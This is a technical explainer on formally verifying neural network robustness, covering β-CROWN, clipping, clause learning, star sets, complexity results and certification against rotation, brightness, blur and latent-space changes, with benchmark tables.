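A split helps only if the bound calculation uses it. For the margin 0.3 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 2, lower slopes of 1 and 0 give the bound 0.3 + x, whose minimum is −0.7. If the verifier splits the first neuron and examines the case where it is on, the neuron's output is exactly x, but the bound is still 0.3 + x. Its minimum over the original range is still −0.7, at x = −1, where the neuron is off.

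β-CROWN corrects this by adding a penalty for breaking the split condition. In this piece x is at least 0, so subtracting βx, for any β of zero or more, can only lower the bound:

margin ≥ 0.3 + x − βx.

The verifier can now take the minimum over the whole range from −1 to 2. The minimum is −0.7 for β = 0, −0.2 for β = 0.5 and 0.3 for β = 1, and the last value proves the piece because it is positive. In the other piece, where the first neuron is off, the bound is 0.3 from the start.

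The input of a neuron deep in a network depends on thousands of pixels, so splitting it at 0 doesn't give a simple range for any of them, as it would if the network had only one input. β-CROWN gives every split neuron its own β and adds the penalties during the backward substitution. It then tunes the βs and the lower slopes together by gradient ascent. As with the slopes, stopping early still gives a sound bound. The calculation runs on graphics processors, which can bound many pieces at once.

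β-CROWN uses conditions on single neurons, but some impossible combinations involve several. GCP-CROWN extends the same penalty method to cutting planes, which can link any neurons in the network. It gets many of these from a mixed-integer solver, which generates them while working on the encoding with the δ variables.

BICCOS derives its constraints from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the piece where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. No counterexample can have that combination, so the verifier may add

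δ₁ + δ₂ + (1 − δ₃) ≤ 2

to its other pieces. BICCOS also tries to drop neurons from the combination. If the proof still works without neuron 3, the constraint becomes δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, which rules out twice as many patterns.

### Clipping away settled inputs

β-CROWN can in theory improve the limits on hidden neurons after every split as well, but there are far too many of them. Verifiers therefore usually calculate these limits once and keep them for every piece, even though each piece covers fewer inputs than the original set. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe a cheaper way to update them, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

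The first version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then x₁ must be at least 0 because x₂ is at most 1. The same holds for x₂. The new box has a quarter of the original area, and the lower limit on another neuron's input, say 2x₁ + x₂, rises from −3 to 0.

Complete clipping uses the constraint itself and gets the exact limit for this region, which is 1. In general, it finds the minimum of a·x + c over a box, subject to a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, by maximising

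(a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + c + βh

over β ≥ 0, where x̂ is the centre of the box and εⱼ is half its width in direction j. As β rises, this expression follows straight lines that bend only where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The algorithm sorts these bending points and picks the best one. In the example they are β = 1 and β = 2, with values of 0 and 1. With several constraints, it adjusts one β at a time.

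For one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds per piece, while recalculating the limits over a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds. In another comparison, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations per problem.

A verifier that splits input ranges can use the failed bound as a constraint. On the range from −1 to 2, the bound 0.3 + x is above zero for every x greater than −0.3, so the property is already proved there. Clipping removes that part and leaves only the range from −1 to −0.3, where the first neuron is off and the second is on. The margin there is 0.3 − x, which is at least 0.6, so the property is proved without any split.

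Zhou and colleagues measured how many pieces α,β-CROWN had to examine with and without clipping:

| Benchmark | Pieces without clipping | Pieces with complete clipping | Reduction | Time without clipping | Time with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 96.3% | 115 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 78.6% | 281 s | 169 s |
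| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 51.8% | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

These networks don't classify images. Clipping also reduced the time much less than it reduced the number of pieces. On the third benchmark, complete clipping nearly doubled the time, because the work on each piece took longer than the time it saved. Relaxed clipping removed 48% of the pieces there and cut the time to 1,166 seconds.

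For image classifiers, the team reports the share of images proved instead:

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | not tested | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
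| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | not tested | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and the last two rows cover 200 competition instances each. Cutting planes account for most of the progress on the first three networks, where clipping mainly saves time. On CNN-B-Adv, for example, clipping reduces the average time per proved image from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds. On the two harder collections, clipping adds more proved images than cutting planes do, but 18.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances remain unsettled.

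### Learning from dead ends

NeuralSAT borrows from SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It treats statements such as "neuron 5 is on" as true-or-false variables. It alternates between choosing values for some of these variables and using bounds and linear programs to check whether a counterexample with those values is still possible.

If the current choices rule out a counterexample, NeuralSAT looks for which of them caused the conflict. Suppose it has set twenty neurons on or off, but setting neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off is enough to rule out a counterexample. It then adds the rule "neuron 3 is off or neuron 8 is on" and applies it in the rest of the search, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A rule about two neurons removes a quarter of all on/off patterns, wherever they lie in the search. BICCOS uses the same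 kind of information, but adds it to the bound calculation as an inequality.

### Following sets forward

nnenum and NNV start at the pixels and follow whole sets of inputs through the network. They describe each set as a star set, which consists of a centre plus multiples of a few fixed vectors, with linear inequalities that limit the multipliers. A weighted sum turns a star set into another star set exactly, as the tool only has to transform the centre and the vectors. A variant called ImageStar does this for the layers of image classifiers.

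At an unstable ReLU, an exact analysis cuts the star set in two. One part adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps the neuron's value, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and sets the value to 0. For the one-input network with x between −1 and 1, the hidden neurons receive (x, −x). Cutting at x = 0 gives the outputs (x, 0) for x ≥ 0 and (0, −x) for x ≤ 0. The margin is 1.2 − x in the first part and 1.2 + x in the second, so its minimum is 0.2 in both.

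At the end, the tool has a list of star sets that together contain exactly the outputs the network can produce. If the property fails, NNV can therefore compute the complete set of counterexamples, while most other verifiers stop at the first. The list can double in length at every unstable neuron, so both tools try coarser sets first. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and uses the exact analysis only if these fail. For larger networks, it also offers a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees.

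### Enumerating patterns instead of images

These methods also enumerate cases, but each case is a pattern of active and inactive neurons or a region of the input space. A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2^k patterns, and in the worst case Reluplex has to check them all. Each pattern covers a region of inputs, including fractional pixel values, and a linear program checks that region exactly.

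A ball of one grey level around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to 10^1466 images. A network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons has between about 10^241 and 10^482 activation patterns, which is far fewer but still too many to list. Branch and bound is practical only because one successful bound can remove many patterns at once. If a piece passes after 20 splits in a network with 800 unstable neurons, its bound has covered up to 2^780 patterns.

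Many patterns never occur for any input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists only the patterns that do occur. In the first hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary through the input space, and these boundaries divide the space into regions. Inside each region, the neurons of the next layer also have flat boundaries, which divide it into smaller regions, and so on through the last hidden layer. The algorithm ignores regions with no volume and solves a linear program in each of the final regions that remain.

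With d inputs and n neurons per layer, each layer can cut a region into at most about n^d pieces. A network with ℓ layers, ℓ − 1 of them hidden, therefore has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The larger of Jia and Rinard's collision-avoidance networks has 5 inputs and seven hidden layers of 100 neurons. Those 700 neurons allow 2^700 (about 10^211) patterns, but the network has at most about 10^70 regions. Rounding the inputs leaves 860,672 cases. For an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, the limit on regions is usually higher than 2^k, so it isn't useful.

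### Why no method is fast on every network

Bunel and colleagues credit Katz's team with proving that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

A standard problem in this class, 3-SAT, shows how logic can hide in a network. It asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Let each variable be a pixel value between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For this condition, add the neuron

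ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which outputs 1 when all three parts are false and 0 for any other choice of true and false. For each pixel, add the term xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only if every pixel is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Proving that the margin is positive on the ball of radius ½ around a mid-grey image is therefore the same as proving that the conditions have no solution.

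NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a network trained on photographs differs from one built from a logic problem. NP-hardness also does not rule out fast verification for networks with few inputs, the case Froese and colleagues examine. They conclude that listing all regions, which takes time n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size, is "essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis".

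### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Froese and colleagues use ETH through another problem, Multicolored Clique. The task is to find one node of each colour in a graph whose nodes have k colours, such that all k chosen nodes are connected to each other. If ETH holds, no algorithm can solve this in time g(k) · n^(o(k)) for a graph with n nodes, where g is any function of k and o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

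They then translate the graph into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input per colour. The value of each input selects a node, and they number the nodes so that the sum of two inputs identifies the pair. The network's highest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains such a group, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. With three colours, that is 6 if the group exists and at most 5 otherwise. A much faster way to find a network's maximum would therefore also find these groups much faster, which ETH rules out.

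In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The paper by Froese's team predates this result.

The claim that region enumeration is essentially optimal loses its support, because ETH can no longer be used to prove that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, or to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. The claim may still be true. Fortnow lists the limit for finding cliques among the results that relied on ETH, and points out that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its implications false.

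Verification is still NP-hard, because the proof never used ETH. The same paper's result that verification is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, for networks with ℓ ≥ 2 layers also still holds. This makes it unlikely that any algorithm runs in time g(d) times a fixed polynomial in the network's size, where g depends only on d. This assumes that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. ETH would have implied that they do, but its refutation doesn't show that they are equal.

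The refutation doesn't give verifiers a faster algorithm either. Fortnow notes that it brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic would probably add too many as well. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, in practice, no version of the algorithm will ever beat clause learning, the technique behind NeuralSAT.

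## How do bound-based tools handle rotation and brightness?

A pixel-noise ball suits bound propagation because it is already a box. The rotated versions of a photograph lie along a curve, and bound propagation can't start from a curve, so a tool must enclose all the transformed images in a simpler set and then bound the margin over that set. If the margin is positive everywhere in the enclosure, it is positive for every transformed image. But the enclosure usually contains images that the transformation can't produce, and if the classifier mislabels even one of those, the proof fails.

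### Two pixels and a brightness shift

For example, an image might have two pixels, x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 150, and a network might have the margin 25 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 60). A brightness shift c between −10 and 10 turns the image into (100 + c, 150 + c). x₁ − x₂ stays at −50, so the ReLU outputs 10 and the margin is 15. Running the network on all 21 whole-number shifts proves robustness for software that uses whole grey levels, but it doesn't cover a shift of 0.5.

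The smallest box around these images lets x₁ vary from 90 to 110 and x₂ from 140 to 160 independently. It contains (110, 140), where the ReLU outputs 30 and the margin is −5. Changing the original's brightness can't produce this image, because one pixel is lighter than in the original and the other is darker. It is still a real counterexample for the box, so even a complete verifier can't prove the box safe. Splitting neurons doesn't help either, because the error arises before the network's first layer.

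Splitting the range of c does help:

| Range of c | x₁ | x₂ | Lowest margin in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 90 to 110 | 140 to 160 | −5 |
| −10 to 0 | 90 to 100 | 140 to 150 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 100 to 110 | 150 to 160 | 5 |

Checking the two smaller boxes proves the property for every real c between −10 and 10. A range of width w gives a lowest margin of 15 − w, so any range narrower than 15 levels passes.

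A verifier can also avoid the split by keeping c as a symbol. The ReLU's input is then (100 + c) − (150 + c) + 60. The c terms cancel, so a single pass gives the exact margin of 15.

### Brightness and contrast on an Airbus classifier

A brightened pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixel and c, so a tool can add the brightness change to the front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then treats c as an input with lower and upper limits, and the enclosure contains exactly the brightened images. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applies this construction to a prototype from Airbus. The network sorts grey 32×32 images taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and "negative" (no object). It has about 8,000 ReLUs and labels 85.3% of the test images correctly.

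A contrast change turns each pixel value x into μ + c(x − μ), where μ is a fixed mean grey level. This is also linear in c for a fixed image. Brightness combines easily with pixel noise because the layer only has to add two unknowns. Combining contrast with noise would require multiplying two unknowns, which most verifiers don't support.

The team used the verifier Marabou on the 1,145 correctly classified test images. Analysis finished for 1,097 of them under brightness changes and noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the numbers of images proved robust were:

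| Largest change | Brightness | Contrast | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | not tested | not tested | 235 |
| 0.1 | 1,073 | 1,103 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 1,044 | 1,065 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 958 | 839 | not tested |
| 0.9 | not tested | 241 | not tested |

At a noise radius of 0.1, Marabou found counterexamples for 829 images. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. Part of this result is inevitable, because a noise radius of 0.1 already allows every brightness shift of up to 0.1, but the size of the gap depends on the network.

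The team also saved work by reusing results. If an image is robust to noise of 0.05 combined with a brightness shift of 0.3, it is robust to any smaller combination, and a counterexample for one combination rules out robustness to every larger one. Their algorithm follows the border between robust and non-robust combinations, which let it settle 59% of them without running the verifier.

Their brightness formula doesn't cut pixel values off at 0 (black) and 1 (white). At a shift of 0.5, every pixel that starts above 0.5 ends up above 1, so the proofs cover different images from those a saturated camera would record. Yang and colleagues include the cut-off in their formula. Two ReLUs can reproduce it exactly, as ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), but this adds neurons for each pixel.

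### Why intervals are loose for rotation

Rotation with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, is harder to express as layers because it takes the sine and cosine of the angle and then multiplies the resulting distances. Mohapatra and colleagues' tool, Semantify-NN, still writes the transformation as extra layers and bounds each operation in turn. Each bound adds some error, and the errors accumulate before the classifier's first layer.

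Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a 3×3 image scaled by up to 2% in either direction. The top left pixel has the value 0.55, its two neighbours have 0.50 and 0.53, and the centre has 0.49. Depending on the scale, the new pixel takes 96% to 100% of its old value and up to 2% of each neighbour's. Interval arithmetic combines the extremes and gives a range from about 0.53 to 0.57, although the true value never exceeds 0.55. The upper limit is too high because it adds 2% of each neighbour's value to 100% of the old value, while the real weights never add up to more than 100%.

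### DeepG: one enclosure for the whole transformation

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the transformation as a single function of its parameters. For each pixel, it finds a line below the curve of possible values and a line above it. The lower line takes three steps:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at several random settings. Use a linear program to find the line that lies as close as possible to these samples without rising above any of them.
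2. Use a Lipschitz constant L to limit the line's overshoot, the most it could rise above the curve between the samples. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest limit until that limit is close to the largest overshoot it has found.
3. Lower the line by this amount.

In the paper's example, a pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line under these points is 1.07 − 0.9φ. This line is not a valid lower bound at φ = 0, where it equals 1.07, because no pixel value exceeds 1. The search bounds the overshoot at 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is valid at every angle from 0 to π/4. The final bound is sound even though the samples are random, since a poor sample only makes it looser.

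DeepG passes these lines to the verifier DeepPoly, which can then keep track of how all the pixels depend on the same angle. To measure the benefit of enclosing the whole transformation at once, Balunović and colleagues also built a version that uses linear bounds for each operation separately. They compared the shares of MNIST images that each method could prove:

| Transformation | Intervals | Lines for each operation | DeepG |
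|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling of up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shear of up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

The paper reports that DeepG proved 87.8% of the images the network classified correctly before rotation, on both MNIST (rotations up to 30°) and CIFAR-10 (up to 10°). On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of the 100 test images correctly and DeepG proved 65 of them, so the certified accuracy is 65% of all 100 images.

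Training made a large difference too. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, DeepG proved 12% of the correctly classified MNIST images robust for an ordinarily trained network. Adding shifted images to the training set raised this to 46.5%, and also adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised it to 77%. Balunović's team included noise training because the gap between the two lines affects the network like a small amount of pixel noise.

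### Fast intervals and training for them

The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead uses plain intervals for both the pixels and the network. It compensates for the loose bounds by splitting the range of angles very finely. The blending weights depend on the angles and the image size but not on the pixel values, so FGV calculates them once for all images. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV skips those.

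For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, FGV uses intervals of 0.0002°, or 100,000 per image. Over one interval, the average pixel varies by only about a seventieth of a grey level. VeriVis has about as many critical parameter values for rotating a 224×224 image by up to 2° as FGV has intervals.

Yang's team also trained networks for this verifier, using Certified Geometric Training (CGT). CGT picks one random angle θ for each batch of images, because calculating worst-case scores for every interval of every training image would take too long. It minimises the same weighted sum of ordinary and worst-case error as interval training for pixel noise, but takes the worst case only over angles from θ − ν to θ + ν. Since θ changes from batch to batch, training gradually covers the whole range. The team chooses ν so that the widest pixel intervals are about as large as the noise radii in ordinary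 certified training, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, FGV verified 94.2% of 10,000 test images for rotations of up to 30°, in less than half a millisecond per image. DeepG had verified 86% of 100 images on its own network, in 19 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, a CGT network reached 80.5% ordinary accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy.

CGT also works for networks that output a number instead of a label. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a steering angle from a road picture, then rotated the pictures by up to 2°. An ordinarily trained network had an average error of 6.1°, but the guaranteed limit on the average error was 97.6°, which is useless for driving. With CGT, the average error was 5.4° and the guaranteed limit was 8.1°.

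### Bent bounds or narrower intervals?

DeepG uses only one line on each side of a pixel's curve, so its enclosure is loose where the curve bends sharply. Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines on each side and take the highest lower line and the lowest upper line at each point, which gives bounds that bend. They sample and correct these lines much as DeepG does, then pass them to Venus, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming.

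Bounds with two lines on each side worked much better than bounds with one when the whole range was enclosed at once. On a convolutional network and 50 MNIST images, the second line raised the share of images proved from 20% to 48% for rotation and from 0% to 32% for shifts. The advantage was small when the range was split first. For a combination of 2° rotation and 2% shear on CIFAR-10, the same verifier proved 66% of the correctly classified images with two lines and 65% with one. DeepG had proved 54.2%, so most of the improvement over DeepG came from the stronger verifier.

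Adding more lines can't make the enclosure smaller than the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the curve, because the enclosure must remain convex. If the curve rises and falls several times, even the hull contains many values that no angle produces.

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, uses single lines as DeepG does but needs little computation for narrow intervals. It replaces the linear program with a formula, since the best line under a set of samples always passes through at least one of them. In DeepG's example, a line through the sample at 0.1 radians stays below the other four samples if its slope is no greater than any of −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. Choosing −0.9, which meets all four limits, gives the same line as before, 1.07 − 0.9φ. Super-DeepG does this for every sample and keeps the best line.

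It also replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with N equal parts. For an interval of width h and a tolerance of ε,

N ≥ L·h/(2ε)

parts are enough to match DeepG's precision. With L = 29 per radian, an interval of 1° and a tolerance of 0.001, N is about 250. Neither calculation depends on the result of an earlier round, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once.

Cohen and colleagues tested rotation on the first 100 images of each collection, with networks that had no training for FGV:

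| Images and largest rotation | Accuracy without rotation | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time per image | Best result for FGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s | 23% |
| TinyImageNet, 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s | 10% |

On MNIST, DeepG reached the same 98% in 210.72 seconds per image, more than 500 times as long as Super-DeepG. On CIFAR-10, Cohen's team measured 2,390 seconds for DeepG and 7.6 seconds for Super-DeepG with matching settings, a factor of 315. Part of these speedups comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an older processor and can't use a graphics processor. Yang and colleagues had measured DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same 65% on CIFAR-10, which is only about ten times as long as Super-DeepG took.

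The 18% is the first substantial result on TinyImageNet for a network that wasn't trained for rotation. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often an attack succeeds, so the network's true robustness could be anywhere from 18% to 59%.

### Why narrower intervals help most

Splitting the range of angles reduces the error of linear bounds faster than it reduces the range, because on a smooth curve the height of the band between two parallel lines shrinks with the square of the range's width. For example, the edge pixel's value is 100 + 100 cos θ (1 − sin θ) as the image turns, so it falls from 200 at 0° to 181.4 at 10°. An interval has to span all 18.6 levels, while two parallel lines can enclose the curve in a band about 0.25 levels high. Splitting at 5° roughly halves the intervals, to 9.1 and 9.6 levels, but it reduces the bands to about 0.08 and 0.05.

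Narrow intervals also tighten the linear bounds inside the network, because fewer neurons are unstable across a 1° range of rotation than across a 6° range.

On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues raised the certified share from 86% to 98% by shortening the intervals from 6° to 1°. They could also lower N from 14,500 to 250, because shorter intervals need less correction. Bent bounds had reached 91% with 6° intervals. Taking more than ten samples per interval made no noticeable difference.

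Batten and colleagues object that every extra interval requires another run of the verifier. This matters for Venus, whose exact search can take many minutes per run, but much less for CROWN, which Super-DeepG uses, because it can bound many intervals at once on a graphics processor. So the better choice depends largely on the verifier.

A verifier proves an image only if every interval passes. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), a verifier split rotations of up to 40° into 200 intervals and proved 82.1% of the intervals, but only 15% of the images. The paper also reuses proofs to reduce the computation that splitting requires. If the bounds for a new interval fall inside a set that the verifier has already proved safe, it can stop early. For small rotations combined with brightness and contrast changes, this made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times faster.

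Splitting more finely doesn't always make interval bounds tight enough to certify an image. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, FGV certified 19% of images with intervals of 0.0002° and 23% with intervals of 0.00002°. Making the intervals another ten times narrower raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image, but the share certified stayed at 23%.

This plateau could not last in exact arithmetic, because Super-DeepG proved that the margin is positive at every angle for 65% of the images, and interval bounds approach the true margin as the intervals shrink. Rounding may explain the plateau. If FGV uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, the angles it can represent near 10° are about 0.000001° apart, which is half the width of the narrowest intervals. On networks trained with CGT, where loose bounds are less of a problem, FGV matches Super-DeepG on CIFAR-10 and is much faster on MNIST.

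### A probabilistic alternative

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks by certifying a smoothed classifier instead of the original network. The smoothed classifier applies many random transformations to the input, such as small rotations, runs the original network on each result and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough majority, a limited further rotation can't change the result. The tool estimates this majority from a sample, so there is a small chance that it certifies an image that is not robust. Once deployed, the smoothed classifier may also need up to 10,000 runs of the original network to label each picture, as Yang and colleagues point out.

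### Haze, blur and a distant fire

Some weather and lens effects are as easy to bound as brightness. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze by replacing each pixel value x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the fog and ε its strength. For a given image, the new pixel values are linear in ε, so an extra layer can represent them exactly.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. Pei and colleagues enumerate the whole-number kernel sizes. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio instead vary the strength of blur, camera shake and sharpening continuously. Their kernel weights change linearly with a parameter, so the effect again fits into a linear layer.

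For example, if three neighbouring pixels have the values 30, 60 and 120, a full blur replaces the middle value with their average, 70. If a parameter t moves the kernel evenly from no blur at 0 to full blur at 1, the middle pixel is 60 + 10t. Every pixel changes linearly with t in this way, so the blurred images lie on a straight line, and the verifier can represent that line exactly instead of enclosing it in a larger set. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* extends the idea to more general kernels and adds independent pixel noise.

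*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verified a network that detects new wildfires in infrared images taken from an aircraft. The network receives two successive frames of 25×25 pixels and returns a confidence score. One test checked whether the score could fall below its starting value as a fire's brightness increased to as much as double its original level. The fire's brightness is a single number that multiplies a fixed pattern, so a linear layer represents it exactly. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved that the score could not fall below its starting value in 1,134 cases and found counterexamples in the other 877 (44%), where a brighter fire could make the network less confident.

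The other test concerned blur. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, and the lens spreads its light over a patch of 5×5 pixels. The pattern depends on four numbers: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, its intensity, and the spread of the blur, which varies between sensors. The manufacturer's formula for this pattern uses operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the formula and placed it in front of the detector. They required the detector to report the fire for every combination of the four numbers.

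With a limit of four hours per case, the verifier proved 548 blur cases, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. A proof took more than two hours on average. The paper gives the total number of blur cases as both 1,698 and 2,011, but these results add up to 2,011.

These proofs cover the patches that the imitation network produces, not those produced by the manufacturer's formula. Refaeli and colleagues checked on separate samples that the two differed by less than the sensor's noise, but samples can't rule out a larger error elsewhere. They plan to verify the imitation network as well.

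### Changes without a formula

No short formula describes how an image changes when a person puts on glasses or a car turns to face the camera. A generative model can learn such changes from examples. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. A set of codes can then serve as a perturbation set.

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of set. A segment connects the codes of two pictures, such as the same object from two angles. An axis set varies only the numbers the model has learned to associate with one feature, such as a beard. A region is a small box around one picture's code.

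Earlier work placed the decoder in front of the classifier and verified the two together. This is slow because decoders are large. It can also mislead, because the classifier appears to be unaffected by beards if the decoder never learned to generate them.

Hanspal and Lomuscio instead attach an encoder to the output of the classifier's early layers. Because the encoder is invertible, the verifier can translate a set of codes back into the values those layers would produce and check only the remaining layers. The decoder is needed only to turn a counterexample into a picture a person can inspect.

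Neither approach can guarantee that the set contains a code for every real picture of the change, and the set may also include codes for pictures that don't belong. Hanspal and Lomuscio measure how well their sets capture the intended changes, but only on examples. A proof for an axis set trained on beards therefore covers only the beards the model has learned to represent, and a real bearded face may have a code outside the set.

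## How does the cost of each approach grow?

Enumeration takes longer when a transformation produces more images, while bound propagation takes longer when its bounds are loose, because the verifier then has to split the problem into more pieces. A larger network makes enumeration only somewhat slower, but it can loosen the bounds enough to make a proof by bound propagation infeasible. Adding a transformation parameter multiplies the work of enumeration and often that of bound propagation too.

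### One run of the network per image

If a transformation can turn a photograph into N distinct images, a proof by enumeration takes

N × (time to make one image + time to classify it).

Pei and colleagues timed VeriVis on a laptop with a four-core processor and an Nvidia GTX 1070 graphics card. They report average times per photograph for VGG-19, their slowest image classifier, and for Rambo, their slowest driving network. Dividing these by the length of each list gives the time per image:

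| Transformation | VGG-19: images | Total time | Per image | Rambo: images | Total time | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 200 | 5.0 s | 25 ms | 200 | 1.6 s | 8 ms |
| Contrast | 32,512 | 225.3 s | 6.9 ms | 32,512 | 75.1 s | 2.3 ms |
| Occlusion | 33,856 | 238.4 s | 7.0 ms | 40,592 | 81.2 s | 2.0 ms |
| Rotation | 95,496 | 714.5 s | 7.5 ms | 106,722 | 242.1 s | 2.3 ms |
| Scaling | 244,036 | 1,798.9 s | 7.4 ms | 230,580 | 596.1 s | 2.6 ms |
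| Shear | 250,000 | 1,863.5 s | 7.5 ms | 238,824 | 596.6 s | 2.5 ms |

The time per image is nearly the same for the five longer lists, as the formula predicts. Brightness takes longer per image, probably because its list is short and the start-up time is spread over fewer images.

Most of the speed comes from batching, which passes many images through the network at once. It cut VGG-19's classification time from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds per image. Without it, the rotations would have taken almost three hours instead of twelve minutes.

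For Rambo, batching cut the classification time to 0.17 milliseconds per image, but the whole process still took at least 2 milliseconds. If both figures are right, classification accounts for less than a tenth of the total, so Pei and colleagues' claim that transforming an image takes much less time than classifying it can't be true for Rambo. A user who wants to check several networks on the same photographs could store the transformed images and save most of the remaining time.

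Network size affects running time less than one might expect. Without batching, MobileNet took 45.3 milliseconds per image and the much larger VGG-16 took 102.9 milliseconds. These times include fixed overheads, so they probably understate how much more arithmetic VGG-16 requires.

The formula gives how much computation a proof takes, but a search for a counterexample can stop at the first wrong label, so enumeration is slow mainly on images where the classifier is robust. MobileNet changed its label at an average of 11,459 of the 95,496 rotations. On a photograph with that many failures, trying the angles in random order would find one after about eight runs.

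### Each new parameter multiplies the list

Twelve minutes is acceptable for one photograph, but checking 1,000 photographs for rotation would take more than eight days. The number of rotated images to check grows roughly with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width gives about eight times as many, and a convolutional network takes about four times as long to process each one. The number of brightness levels does not depend on the image's size.

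Combining transformations costs far more. Suppose a user wants to cover every combination of a rotation of up to 2°, a brightness shift of up to 100 levels and a translation of up to 10 pixels. With VeriVis's counts, that makes

95,496 × 200 × 400 ≈ 7.6 billion images.

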